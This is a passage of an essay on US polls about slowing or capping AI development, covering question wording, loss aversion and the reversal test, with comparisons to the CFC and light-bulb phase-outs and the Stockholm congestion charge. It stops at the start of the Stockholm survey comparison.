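American support for banning TikTok fell by 18 percentage points in under a year and a half, before anyone had lost the app. Polls about slowing AI likewise measure opinion of a restriction before anyone has lost anything to it, since nobody in the United States has yet lived under a cap on AI. In most of these polls, a majority favors going more slowly, even when the question mentions slower progress or competition with China. A ban on more capable models is popular when the only alternative is no rules at all, but unpopular when people can choose safety standards instead.

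### Most Americans say AI is moving too fast

In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked 2,140 American adults about the speed of AI development. Sixty-four percent said it was too fast and 8 percent said it was too slow, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76 percent said "too fast", as did 54 percent of Republicans. Another 27 percent of adults thought the pace was about right (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

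Other polls found similar results. In February 2026, 63 percent of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent said the pace was about right, 2 percent said it was too slow and 16 percent were not sure, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In an Economist/YouGov poll in May, 71 percent said AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). AP-NORC and Pew found almost the same share saying "too fast", although far more people told Pew they were not sure. The majority therefore probably doesn't come from people without a view being forced to pick an answer.

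People who say AI is developing "too fast" may want anything from one more month of testing to a halt to all training, so a government can't tell from that answer what they want it to do. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 adults. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved that advanced AI was safe. More than a third must have supported both. Many people apparently see a conditional pause as a way of slowing AI down.

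### Naming what a slowdown would cost

Several pollsters have asked whether people would still want caution if it meant slower progress or a stronger China. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) describes a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that studies technological competition between countries. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) covers a Fox News poll of registered voters. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports on Change Research's April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters. In March 2026, the Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether limited regulation or strict regulation was the bigger risk.

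| Survey | Possible cost of caution | Chose rules or caution | Chose speed or light regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Slower development | 80% | 9% |
| Balara, December 2025 | Not staying ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 | 2 in 10 |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | China may become the world leader | 43% | 33% |
| Swartz, April 2026 | China may take the lead | A majority | A minority |

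Respondents who chose rules in these polls accepted that they might forgo some progress. Loss aversion gives them little reason to object to this, because most have never had the models a slowdown would delay.

The phrase "slower development" also leaves unclear what people would have to wait for. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in early 2026, 57 percent of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research over the next ten years, and 16 percent expected a negative one. Medical research was the only one of the 13 areas in the centre's two 2026 surveys where optimists outnumbered pessimists. Support for a slowdown would probably be lower if pollsters asked about delaying a cancer treatment by two years rather than delaying AI "capabilities".

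Wording can also set the reference point. Gallup asked whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security or reduce them to move faster. This wording makes the rules sound like the status quo, although the United States had few federal rules written for AI in 2025. The Napolitan News Service asked about "imposing" strict regulations, which makes light regulation sound like the status quo.

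In the voting model, a loss-averse voter can oppose a rule before it passes but defend it once it is in force. Rules led by 71 points in Gallup's poll and by 10 in Napolitan's, which fits this pattern. But only Napolitan's question mentioned China and described the regulations as strict, and either difference could explain much of the gap.

The threat of falling behind China should also be a good test of loss aversion, because a lead is something a country can lose. Swartz notes that most voters want to keep America's lead in AI but choose safety when they have to pick between the two. One reason may be that few think the country has much of a lead. In the Gallup survey, 79 percent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, but only 12 percent thought it was moving ahead. Another reason may be that many people care only moderately about leading.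 In June 2026, about four in ten adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that American leadership in AI was extremely or very important, while 22 percent said it was not too important or not important at all.

### The same ban against different alternatives

The available alternatives can matter more than any of this. For AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), pollsters gave 1,007 likely voters a series of choices between two policies on 10 and 11 June 2026. The first three choices used these policies:

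- No regulation: users alone would be responsible for illegal uses of AI.
- Standards: companies would have to build safeguards into their most advanced models against extreme risks, such as help with bioweapons or escape from human control.
- A temporary ban: nobody could build systems more powerful than today's until research had proved that they would be safe.

The ban is a cap because it leaves today's models in use. The survey also asked voters about a ban in their own community on new data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models.

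| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Temporary ban or standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Local data-centre ban or data centres without AI rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| Local data-centre ban or data centres with AI safeguards | 38% | 47% | 15% |

Support for the cap fell from 63 percent to 21 percent when the alternative was standards rather than no regulation. These answers are consistent, because a voter who ranks standards first and the cap second will choose the cap over no regulation but standards over the cap. At least 42 percent of voters (63 minus 21) must have preferred the cap to no regulation but not to standards.

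A simple model reproduces these results without any loss aversion. Suppose voters differ in how strict they want policy to be, on a scale from 0 to 10. No regulation is at 0, standards are at 5 and the ban is at 10, and each voter picks whichever option is nearer to their ideal. Among people who had an opinion, 91 percent chose standards over no regulation, 79 percent chose the ban over no regulation, and 24 percent chose the ban over standards. The following ideals would produce exactly those figures:

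| Ideal strictness | Share of voters |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5 | 9% |
| 2.5 to 5 | 12% |
| 5 to 7.5 | 55% |
| Above 7.5 | 24% |

The 55 percent who prefer standards cause the reversal, because when standards aren't an option, a ban is closer to what they want than no regulation.

Loss aversion depends on a person's starting point, but every question in this survey used today's AI as the starting point and changed only the alternative. A survey testing for loss aversion would offer everyone the same choice between standards and a ban, but tell half the respondents that standards were already in force and the other half that the ban was.

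The wording favored standards by implying that companies could build safeguards that work. Voters who doubt that anyone knows how to control a much more capable model have less reason to choose standards. In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Taken literally, that would also cap AI capabilities, at a higher level than the ban would. It may have been more popular because voters weren't offered an alternative, or because they expected companies to meet the condition.

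Given these results, a cap might well win a legislative vote against doing nothing. But its opponents could propose standards as a compromise, and most of its supporters would probably prefer them. Navigator Research found a similar pattern when it tested replies to an argument for building more data centres. A reply calling for construction to slow or stop led by 4 points, while one calling for data centres that protect consumers and the environment led by 44.

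### Leading questions

Critics of such polls suspect that sponsors who want regulation write questions that produce support for it. Some of the AI Policy Institute's questions deserve the criticism. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the exact wording of one, which presented a serious risk of losing control of AI as a fact and added that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. Voters could only agree or disagree with the whole statement, and 84 percent agreed. People tend to agree with a statement when they hear no argument against it. Another question, about a formal safety review, included the objection that it could create red tape and slow innovation, and 65 percent supported the review while 19 percent opposed it.

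The institute says its forced-choice questions pair each option with the strongest objection to it, but the three that compare standards, a ban and no regulation mention no drawback of standards or a ban. "No regulation" is also an easy option to reject. Respondents preferred required safety reviews by 65 percent to 22 over a more realistic alternative, the voluntary testing that some companies already allow the government to do.

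In 2023 the institute paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions and got similar results, which is good evidence that its samples were sound. But YouGov used identical wording, so any leading question would have biased both sets of answers.

Pollsters with no obvious stake in AI policy, such as AP-NORC and Pew, also find majorities who think AI is moving too fast, so biased wording cannot explain the general result. Biased wording matters more for how strict a policy people seem to want, but even there the answer options can matter more than the sponsor's views. The Future of Life Institute found almost two-thirds in favour of a pause. The AI Policy Institute, which also works on the dangers of advanced AI, found only 21 percent in favour of a ban when respondents could choose standards instead.

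### Does using AI turn people against restrictions?

None of these polls measured support for a rule that would take away AI tools respondents already use. The closest evidence comes from comparing people who use AI with people who don't. In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 adults. It defined heavy users as those who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month.

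| | No use in past month | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be bad for the United States | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Government has regulated AI too little | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| Government has regulated AI about the right amount | 15% | 21% | 29% |
| Government has regulated AI too much | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 64% | 60% | 60% |

Heavy users are much less gloomy about AI than non-users, but almost as likely to want more regulation, and the 8-point gap could be due to chance. The heavy users who don't want more rules mostly think the present amount is about right, as one would expect from people content with their tools, and very few want the government to do less.

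The results were very different for TikTok, where 45 percent of non-users and 12 percent of users supported a ban in early 2025. A ban would have taken the app away from its users, while more regulation of AI companies need not take anything from people who use chatbots. Loss aversion would predict this contrast, but TikTok users also differ from AI users in other ways, and "ban" is a stronger word than "regulate".

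Even the gaps in the table may come from differences in who uses AI, not from the effects of using it. People who already like the technology are more likely to take it up, so heavy users may have been more optimistic before they started. Some heavy users had little choice about using AI, which would make the group less favourable towards it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 31 percent of workers say their job requires them to use AI.

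AI use and demand for regulation have risen together. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who volunteered that they had never used AI tools fell from 33 percent in April 2025 to 27 percent in March 2026, while the share who said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69 to 74 percent. If familiarity quickly reduced support for restriction, the second share should have fallen.

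These trends could still mask a small effect. If going from no use to heavy use lowered demand for regulation by the full 8 points, and a tenth of adults made that change, the national figure would fall by only 0.8 points. A single alarming news story about AI could easily cancel that out.

Attitudes to AI as a whole have also grown more negative as people have become more familiar with it. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 70 percent of Americans call themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 64 percent in 2024. But the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in 2026, close to the 40 percent Gallup recorded in 2023. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), based on a survey of 3,152 adults in June 2026, found that use and knowledge of AI had risen over the past year, while trust had barely changed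 and optimism about the economy and jobs had fallen.

Hedonic adaptation could explain part of this cooling, since people stop being excited by tools they use every day. But adaptation should leave people indifferent, and more of them now think AI does harm. Worry about jobs seems to explain that better. The share who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years rose from 73 to 79 percent in a year.

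Opinions of AI have worsened most among young adults. The share of people aged 18 to 29 who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 36 percent in 2025 and 47 percent in 2026. In Annenberg's summer survey, people under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to be heavy users of AI (37 percent versus 21 percent), but also more likely to expect it to be bad for the country (47 percent versus 30 percent).

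Other polls find the opposite age pattern. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 73 percent of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41 percent of those under 35. In the Economist/YouGov poll, 79 percent of people aged 65 and over thought AI was moving too fast, a higher share than in the population as a whole. Results on jobs also conflict. Quinnipiac University found the youngest adults the most pessimistic, while CBS News found in May 2026 that younger people were relatively less gloomy. Some of these differences may come from the questions, since a person can worry little about dangerous AI and a great deal about finding a first job. Age is therefore a poor guide to how using AI affects people's opinions of it.

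Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both its spring and summer surveys, so researchers could compare those who had started using AI more with those who had cut back. An experiment would provide stronger evidence. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned people to give up AI for two weeks, but measured loneliness and social life, not opinions about policy. Researchers could offer free subscriptions to a random half of a group of non-users and ask everyone several months later about a cap and a withdrawal. If familiarity creates resistance mainly through fear of loss, the new users should turn against a withdrawal much more than against a cap.

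### How much do people care?

A majority in a poll may have little political effect if AI hardly influences how people vote. In *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, Balara (2026) reports that 40 percent of registered voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37 percent called it very urgent. But voters can call any number of issues urgent. To find out how much AI matters to them, a pollster would have to ask them to rank it against issues such as prices, health care and immigration.

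Several results suggest that opinions about AI are still loosely held. In Annenberg's summer survey, 24 percent of adults had heard little or nothing about AI. People's spring and summer answers about AI's likely effect on the country had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, and those who chose a party split almost evenly between Democrats and Republicans, so a voter who wants to slow AI may not know which party to reward.

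Data centres are an exception. Opposition to building them nearby rose from 49 to 61 percent between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys, and strong opposition rose from 31 to 44 percent. The rise was just as large among people Annenberg interviewed twice, so a change in the sample didn't cause it. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres featured prominently in major races before the November 2026 midterm elections.

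Loss aversion probably helps the side that wants restriction when the question is about a local data centre. People who live near a proposed site compare it with their area as it is now, so they see possible noise and higher electricity bills as losses, while the benefits go mostly to people elsewhere. Heavy users of AI opposed local data centres about as much as non-users did, perhaps because they didn't expect their chatbot to get worse if the data centre were built elsewhere. If enough communities refused, though, companies would have less computing power to train new models, which would slow frontier AI even if nobody had voted for a slowdown.

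### Is the wish to slow AI itself a bias?

Status quo bias could also explain why so many people want to slow AI. They may overrate the dangers of changing the world because they are used to it as it is. On this view, the polls measure a bias in favour of restriction, and the public would accept faster progress if it judged that progress fairly.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect this kind of bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006). If someone thinks increasing some quantity would be bad, the test is to ask whether reducing it would be good. If they think that would be bad too, they should explain why the present amount is about the best one. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias. Their main example is human intelligence. Many people object to raising it through biotechnology, but hardly anyone thinks humanity would be better off slightly less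 intelligent, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had stopped at exactly the right level.

People who say AI is progressing "too fast" pass the reversal test because they think a slower pace would be better, so they aren't defending the present one. The 27 percent who told AP-NORC that the pace was about right would need to explain why neither a faster nor a slower pace would be better.

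The test is harder for people who support a cap to pass. They object to models more capable than today's, but most would presumably also object to going back to the models of 2023, so they have to explain why today's level is the right place to stop. A cap in June 2026 would have frozen AI at a higher level than a cap in July 2025, and the two levels can hardly both have been ideal.

One reply is that a change in either direction would hurt some people. Going back to older models would disrupt the work of everyone who relies on newer ones, and more capable models could put some people out of work. A person can therefore reasonably oppose both changes without thinking that today's level is perfect. But most of this harm would happen once, whereas the benefits of better AI could last for decades, so the harm is a better argument for changing slowly than for never changing.

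The other reply is that some mistakes are irreversible. Suppose a new model would bring benefits worth 1 during its first year, but might cause permanent harm worth 100. If another year of safety research would halve the probability of that harm, p, waiting would reduce the expected harm from 100p to 50p but forgo benefits worth 1. Waiting is worthwhile if p is above 2 percent, even for someone with a λ of 1. If the research would remove only a tenth of the risk, p would have to be above 10 percent. A supporter of a cap can use this argument without thinking today's models are ideal, because they are just the most capable models whose dangers people have already seen.

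Delay can also do irreversible harm, since a patient may die waiting for a treatment that better AI would have found. The disagreement is then about how likely each kind of harm is and how much a delay would reduce the risk, which the reversal test cannot settle.

Bostrom and Ord also describe a double reversal test for people who give such reasons. They imagine a poison in the water supply that will make everyone less intelligent, and a therapy that exactly offsets the loss. Most people would accept the therapy. Years later the poison disappears, and everyone will become more intelligent than before unless doctors undo the therapy. Someone who wouldn't undo it seems to have no good objection to raising intelligence, since they accept the same increase when it happens this way.

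An AI version of the test might begin with a chip shortage that threatens to make models less capable, so engineers write better software to keep them at today's level. When the shortage ends, the same software would make the models more capable than today's. Someone who supported a cap only out of attachment to the present might be happy to let that happen, but someone who feared losing control of AI would pass the test by wanting to hold the software back until it was safe.

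The polls give some idea of whether people who support slowing AI do so more often for good reasons or out of bias. In the AP-NORC survey, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. The first answer fits the argument from irreversible risk, and the second the argument from transition costs. But people can give good reasons for a preference that began as a bias. To check for this, a pollster could ask supporters of a cap whether they would rather have the models of three years ago, and then ask those who said no why today's models are the right place to stop.

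## Phase-outs of CFCs and incandescent light bulbs

Unlike a cap on AI, the phase-outs of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and incandescent light bulbs have already affected nearly every household, and people reacted to them very differently. Few consumers complained when CFCs, the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, disappeared. But Germans hoarded incandescent bulbs when they were phased out. In the United States, the first Trump administration halted the bulb rules, and a bill to end them was before a Senate committee in September 2026. Much of the difference seems to come from how good the replacements were when the rules took effect.

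### Spray cans

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift up to the ozone layer and destroy it. The layer shields the earth from ultraviolet rays that can cause skin cancer. Some Americans boycotted aerosol sprays, and some companies gave up CFCs before any government told them to. In June 1975 SC Johnson, the country's fifth-largest maker of aerosols, stopped using them. SC Johnson recalls that an industry executive had urged it to wait for a longer study instead of acting on "emotion". Oregon banned CFC sprays the same month, according to the New Jersey Institute of Technology's timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*. Federal regulators did not propose a phase-out until October 1976.

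The federal ban began two years later. The Environmental Protection Agency's press release *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products* (1978) reports that CFCs released from aerosols had already fallen from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977. The agency told consumers that they "may not notice any difference", since many manufacturers had switched to other gases or to pumps. Chemical companies had to stop making CFCs for most sprays in October 1978, and spray makers had to stop using them in December. Shops could sell their remaining stock. Some medical inhalers and aircraft maintenance products were exempt.

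The Consumer Product Safety Commission expected the change to affect between a third and a half of the 2.4 billion aerosol cans sold in the United States each year. But most of the other cans already used different propellants, so shoppers could find a substitute on the same shelf.

For consumers, the reference point was a can of hairspray that worked. Few had any reason to care which gas pushed the spray out, so they lost almost nothing when it changed, and loss aversion had little to amplify. People could also see a rise in skin cancer as a loss compared with the present, which made restricting CFCs easier to support.

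### Refrigerators took longer

In 1978 the EPA expected to decide within about a year whether to control CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners. It did not order cuts in total production until August 1988. The gases were just as harmful to the ozone layer in these machines, but harder to replace. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that refrigerator makers had planned to meet a new energy-efficiency law by using better CFC-based insulation. A car industry representative said car makers could tolerate an "orderly" phase-out that left time to develop alternatives.

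Doubts about the science also delayed the phase-out of CFCs, and DuPont, the largest producer with a quarter of the world market, encouraged them. In the late 1970s and early 1980s it argued that further rules should wait for more research. It later explained that it had expected any ozone loss to be gradual, which would leave time to settle the question first.

The company already had a possible replacement, HFC-134a, which became the leading substitute. It identified the gas in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site. But refrigerator makers had little reason to redesign their products around a new gas while CFCs were cheap and legal.

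In September 1987 the United States and 22 other countries agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut their production and imports of certain CFCs to half of 1986 levels by 1998, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1993). Around the time of the signing, DuPont applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives. In March 1988 the company announced that it would phase out CFCs altogether, after what the business-school case study *DuPont's Choice* (INSEAD, 2026) describes as almost two decades of evasion. The deadline was the turn of the century, according to Glas in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*.

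DuPont had several reasons at once to change its mind. The evidence of ozone loss had become much stronger, the treaty meant the CFC market would shrink, and the company had an alternative to sell. Falkner (2005) argues that companies' decisions about technology help shape international rules, so DuPont's new position may have been both a result of the first limits and a cause of the later, stricter ones.

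Even then, DuPont resisted a faster phase-out. In January 1990 it testified that ending CFC production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry warnings about regulation. Industrialised countries stopped production for nearly all uses at the end of 1995, and no such disruption followed. DuPont may have underestimated how well its customers would adapt, or exaggerated the danger to gain time.

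Poorer countries had a stronger objection, because many of their citizens did not yet own a refrigerator and more expensive gases would make one harder to afford. In March 1989 these countries opposed a faster timetable because of the cost of substitutes and doubts about the science, according to NJIT. The treaty already gave them ten extra years to comply. In 1990 its members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay poorer ones the extra cost of switching. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

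The CFC phase-out changed little that households in rich countries would notice. The rules limited the production and import of CFCs, so people could keep their old refrigerators until they wore out and then buy ones that used a different gas. Owners of older cars probably lost the most, because a leaking air conditioner needed a refill of a gas that was getting scarce. People who used sprays had so little to complain about that there was hardly any dissatisfaction to fade. Manufacturers still print "CFC free" on cans decades after the ban, according to Waste360's *Despite CFCs Being Banned for Decades from Consumer Products*, which suggests that some shoppers don't know that rival products can't use CFCs either.

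### Germans hoard light bulbs

Unlike the replacements for CFCs, the replacement for incandescent bulbs was something people saw every evening. Their reference point was a cheap bulb that lit up at once and gave a warm light. Compact fluorescent bulbs, the main alternative when the phase-outs began, cost more and contained a little mercury. They started poorly at low temperatures, most could not be dimmed, and many people found their light cold or dull. Bulbs based on light-emitting diodes (LEDs) had fewer of these faults but were far more expensive at the time.

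The bulbs that replaced incandescents used much less power. A standard 60-watt incandescent gives 13 to 14 lumens (a measure of light) per watt, compared with 55 to 70 for a compact fluorescent and 60 to 100 for an LED, according to EPA's *Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007 (EISA)* (2011). If electricity costs 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, using the old bulb for three hours a day costs about $7.90 a year. An equally bright LED that gives 80 lumens per watt costs about $1.30 a year to run. An LED that cost $20 more would take about three years to pay for itself.

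The European Union began its phase-out in September 2009 with frosted bulbs and the brightest clear ones, and extended it to weaker bulbs over the next three years. German sales of the old bulbs rose by 17 percent in the first quarter of 2009, according to the country's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt. They rose by about 35 percent over the first half of the year, and some German shops said sales of 100-watt bulbs had risen by 600 percent since the end of July (China Daily's *Hoarding energy-guzzling bulbs ahead of EU ban* (2009)). In *Germans hoard incandescent bulbs* (Nickisch, 2009), a Berlin saleswoman said her customers found the new light harsher. In 2010, a German engineer began selling the old bulbs online as small heaters, until the authorities stopped him.

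Sales of the old bulbs fell elsewhere in Europe under the same rule. In that first quarter, they fell by 8.6 percent in France, 22.5 percent in Britain and 34.5 percent in the Netherlands, though the British fall was partly due to shops that had already begun to withdraw the bulbs voluntarily. After the first stage took effect, sales of compact fluorescents rose by 30 percent across Europe by the end of the year but fell by 5 percent in Germany, according to IEEE Spectrum (2010). French and Dutch households were losing the same bulb as German ones, so loss aversion alone cannot explain the rush in Germany.

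### Happy with the new bulbs, against the ban

In 2007, President George W. Bush signed a law requiring US household bulbs to become about 25 percent more efficient, starting in 2012. It did not ban incandescent bulbs outright. Shops were soon selling improved versions that used 28 percent less power and met the standard, according to *USA Today poll shows overwhelming support for energy saving light bulbs*, from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group.

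In February 2011 a USA Today/Gallup survey of 1,016 adults found that most supported the law. Seventy-one percent had replaced bulbs at home with compact fluorescents or LEDs, and 84 percent were satisfied with the alternatives (EdisonReport's *USA TODAY Poll* (2011)). Those who disliked the new bulbs called them too dim or too expensive, according to ABC7 Chicago. But in July a Rasmussen poll found 67 percent against a ban and 20 percent in favour.

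The wording probably explains much of the gap. Rasmussen told people that the law was "effectively banning" traditional bulbs and would allow "only more expensive light bulbs" (Rasmussen Reports' *Questions*, 2011). It also mentioned that the new bulbs should last longer and save energy, but asked only whether the sale of traditional bulbs should "be banned". In a Maine poll that asked about efficiency standards instead, 66 percent favoured them for light bulbs and 28 percent opposed them (NRDC's *New Poll Reveals Maine Residents Support Strong Lighting and Appliance Efficiency Standards*).

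Together, the two national polls suggest that at least four in ten opponents of the ban were satisfied with their new bulbs. If 84 percent of the 71 percent who had switched were satisfied, then about 60 percent of adults liked their new bulbs, while 67 percent opposed a ban. These groups add up to 127 percent, so at least 27 percent of adults must belong to both. This is a rough estimate, since the polls had different respondents, and someone may like an LED in the hallway but not in the bedroom.

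Many of these people seem to have objected to the government making the choice. In early 2014, Rasmussen found that 72 percent of adults thought it was not the government's job to tell people which bulbs to use, while 18 percent thought it was (Reason's *Poll*). The phase-out had just reached 40- and 60-watt bulbs, the last common sizes. Sixty percent of adults opposed the ban, down 7 points from 2011, and a quarter said they or someone they knew had stocked up on bulbs beforehand (Rasmussen Reports' *60% Still Oppose Government's Light Bulb Ban*).

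### Rollback and return

The 2007 law also provided for a second stage, a minimum of 45 lumens per watt from 2020, which no ordinary incandescent bulb can reach. Consumer groups expected this standard to save the typical household $115 a year by 2025 (Consumer Federation of America, 2019). That saving is spread over twelve electricity bills, so it is easier to overlook than the price of a bulb in a shop.

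In 2019 the first Trump administration cancelled the coming phase-out. AP's *Administration switches off rule for thriftier light bulbs* quotes the president's reason, that "what's saved is not worth it". The conservative broadcaster Rush Limbaugh had campaigned for years for the freedom to buy the old bulbs. The manufacturers' trade association welcomed the decision, arguing that the Energy Department had misread the law when it extended the rules to more kinds of bulb (Green Building Advisor's *Energy Department Reverses Light Bulb Standards*).

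Under President Biden, the Department of Energy (2022) reinstated the 45-lumen standard, and since August 2023 shops have been barred from selling household bulbs that fall short of it. A stricter standard for manufacturers is due in July 2028. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump signed an order aimed at rolling back the rules. Gantert (2026), in *Trump Sought to Reverse Ban on Incandescent Light Bulbs*, explains that the order has done little to return the old bulbs to the market. Going further would probably require an act of Congress.

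In July 2026 the Energy Department announced that it was moving to "permanently end" appliance mandates. Its proposal would make new standards harder to write but would not repeal any existing bulb standard, according to the trade publication inside.lighting's *DOE Seeks New Path for Future Light Bulb Standards* (2026). Senator Mike Lee's Liberating Incandescent Technology Act would repeal the existing bulb standards. The bill was on a Senate committee's agenda on 30 September 2026, according to the climate-politics site Hill Heat's *Markup of the Slaughter Our Sequoias Act, Permit Reform Bills* (2026).

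The market has meanwhile shifted to LEDs. In April 2026 Gantert found six leftover halogen bulbs, a more efficient type of incandescent, on sale for $64.90, or almost $11 each. LEDs often cost less than $20 for a whole pack. Repealing the rules would not make the old bulbs cheap again unless manufacturers mass-produced them again.

### How much was loss aversion?

Loss aversion probably played only a small part in the backlash against the bulb phase-out. The amounts of money were tiny, and experiments with gambles found no loss aversion for sums of a few dollars. Hoarding doesn't prove loss aversion either, because people who prefer the old light have good reason to stock up before the bulbs disappear, even if they weigh losses and gains equally (λ = 1).

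Poor replacements explain the early complaints better. If the colder light and higher price caused the resentment, it should have faded as LEDs got better and cheaper, and to some extent it did. By 2026 organised criticism of the light itself came from small groups such as the Soft Lights Foundation, a nonprofit that also believes LEDs may harm people's health. But opposition fell slowly at first, by only 7 points between 2011 and 2014, although LEDs were still fairly expensive then.

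Dislike of mandates has lasted longest, and it doesn't depend on the new bulbs being bad. Lee asks what the government can't dictate if it can dictate the type of light bulb people use. Ben Lieberman of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours deregulation, believes LEDs would have won customers without any rules, just as word processors replaced typewriters. If he is right, the rules sped up the switch but caused a political fight. The objection to mandates was weaker against CFC rules, since consumers seldom chose a propellant and one person's spray can could damage the ozone layer for everyone.

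Inertia also accounted for some of the resistance. In a 2011 survey by the bulb maker Sylvania, about half of respondents planned to wait until after the phase-out before switching, although most said they were excited about it (BuildingGreen's *Survey Shows Majority Aware of Incandescent Phase-Out*). Only 56 percent knew about the phase-out, so the rest could hardly have resented it as a loss.

### What would replace a better AI model?

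For someone who uses a chatbot today, a cap is gentler than either phase-out, because the existing model is its own substitute.

| Restriction | What people are used to | What they get instead | What they lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC spray ban, 1978 | A spray that works | The same spray with another gas, or a pump | Almost nothing |
| First bulb rules, 2009–2014 | Cheap bulbs with a warm light | Halogens, compact fluorescents or costly LEDs | Some light quality, a low price and a choice |
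| Withdrawal of an AI model | Today's model | An older or rival model | Whatever the replacement does worse |
| Cap on AI models | Today's model | Today's model | Improvements they were expecting |

People could still object that the government has no business deciding on a cap, as they did with light bulbs even after the bad bulbs were gone. So far this objection seems weaker for AI. Most voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey preferred a cap to no regulation, perhaps because losing control of AI sounds worse than wasting electricity.

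The comparison fails in the last row of the table. People still had refrigeration and light after the phase-outs of CFCs and incandescent bulbs. But if a more capable model would have found a new drug, nothing available under a cap would do the same job. This loss is like the one people suffer when governments stop a technology before the public has used it, as many did with supersonic airliners.

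AI companies would also have more reason to resist than CFC producers did. DuPont could accept the end of CFCs partly because it expected to sell the same customers another gas. An AI company under a cap could keep selling its current models, but it would have no permitted substitute for the one it had planned. Safety standards would put some companies in a position closer to DuPont's, since a company with better safeguards than its rivals could gain from a rule that required them. Compensation would also be harder. The Multilateral Fund could work out what it cost a factory to change gases, but nobody can calculate the value of the benefits lost when a model is never built.

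Withdrawing a model resembles the phase-outs more closely, and people's reaction would depend on the replacement. If a government waited until a safer model was equally useful, most people might react as they did to the new hairspray. If it acted earlier, they would be in the position of Germans facing their first compact fluorescents, but the change would be more abrupt. Old bulbs and refrigerators kept working until they wore out, so each household switched at its own pace. A model that runs on a company's computers stops for everyone on the same day, and users can't stock up on it. They can keep copies only of models whose weights developers have published, though those copies don't wear out.

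## Road charges in Stockholm and New York

Stockholm and New York both introduced congestion charges for driving into the city centre. Pollsters questioned residents before and after each charge began, so these are among the best-measured cases of people losing something free and getting used to the loss. Among Stockholm residents with an opinion, support rose from a third to two-thirds. Support also rose in New York, but by less, and the polls there are harder to compare.

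### Stockholm tries out a charge

Before the 2002 election, Stockholm's Social Democratic mayor promised not to introduce road tolls. Her party won, but it needed the Greens' support to govern Sweden, and in exchange the Greens demanded a full-scale trial of a congestion charge. In *The Stockholm congestion charges*, Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues (2012) quote an official who later said that local Social Democrats had privately seen the plan as "the most expensive way ever devised to commit political suicide". Opponents, confident of winning, called for a referendum, which politicians scheduled for after the trial.

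Stockholm's trial of congestion charges ran from 3 January to 31 July 2006. Drivers paid €1 to €2 each time they entered or left the inner city on a weekday, up to €6 a day. *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Eliasson, 2014) reports that the city hoped to cut traffic across the boundary by 10 to 15 percent. Traffic fell by 28 percent in January and by spring had settled at 20 to 22 percent below its 2005 level. Congestion fell by 30 to 50 percent.

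When the charge ended, traffic rebounded at once but stayed 5 to 10 percent below its 2005 level. Börjesson and colleagues suggest that the trial had pushed some drivers to discover alternatives they preferred, while others had already paid for one, such as a motorcycle. In September, 53 percent of the city's voters chose to bring the charge back. Some surrounding municipalities held their own votes, and including those would have produced a majority against the charge. However, only municipalities where polls already showed a majority against it had organised votes. The charge returned permanently in August 2007, and traffic fell by about as much as before.

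### Opponents who stopped minding

*The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* compares six surveys that asked people how they would vote in a referendum on the charge:
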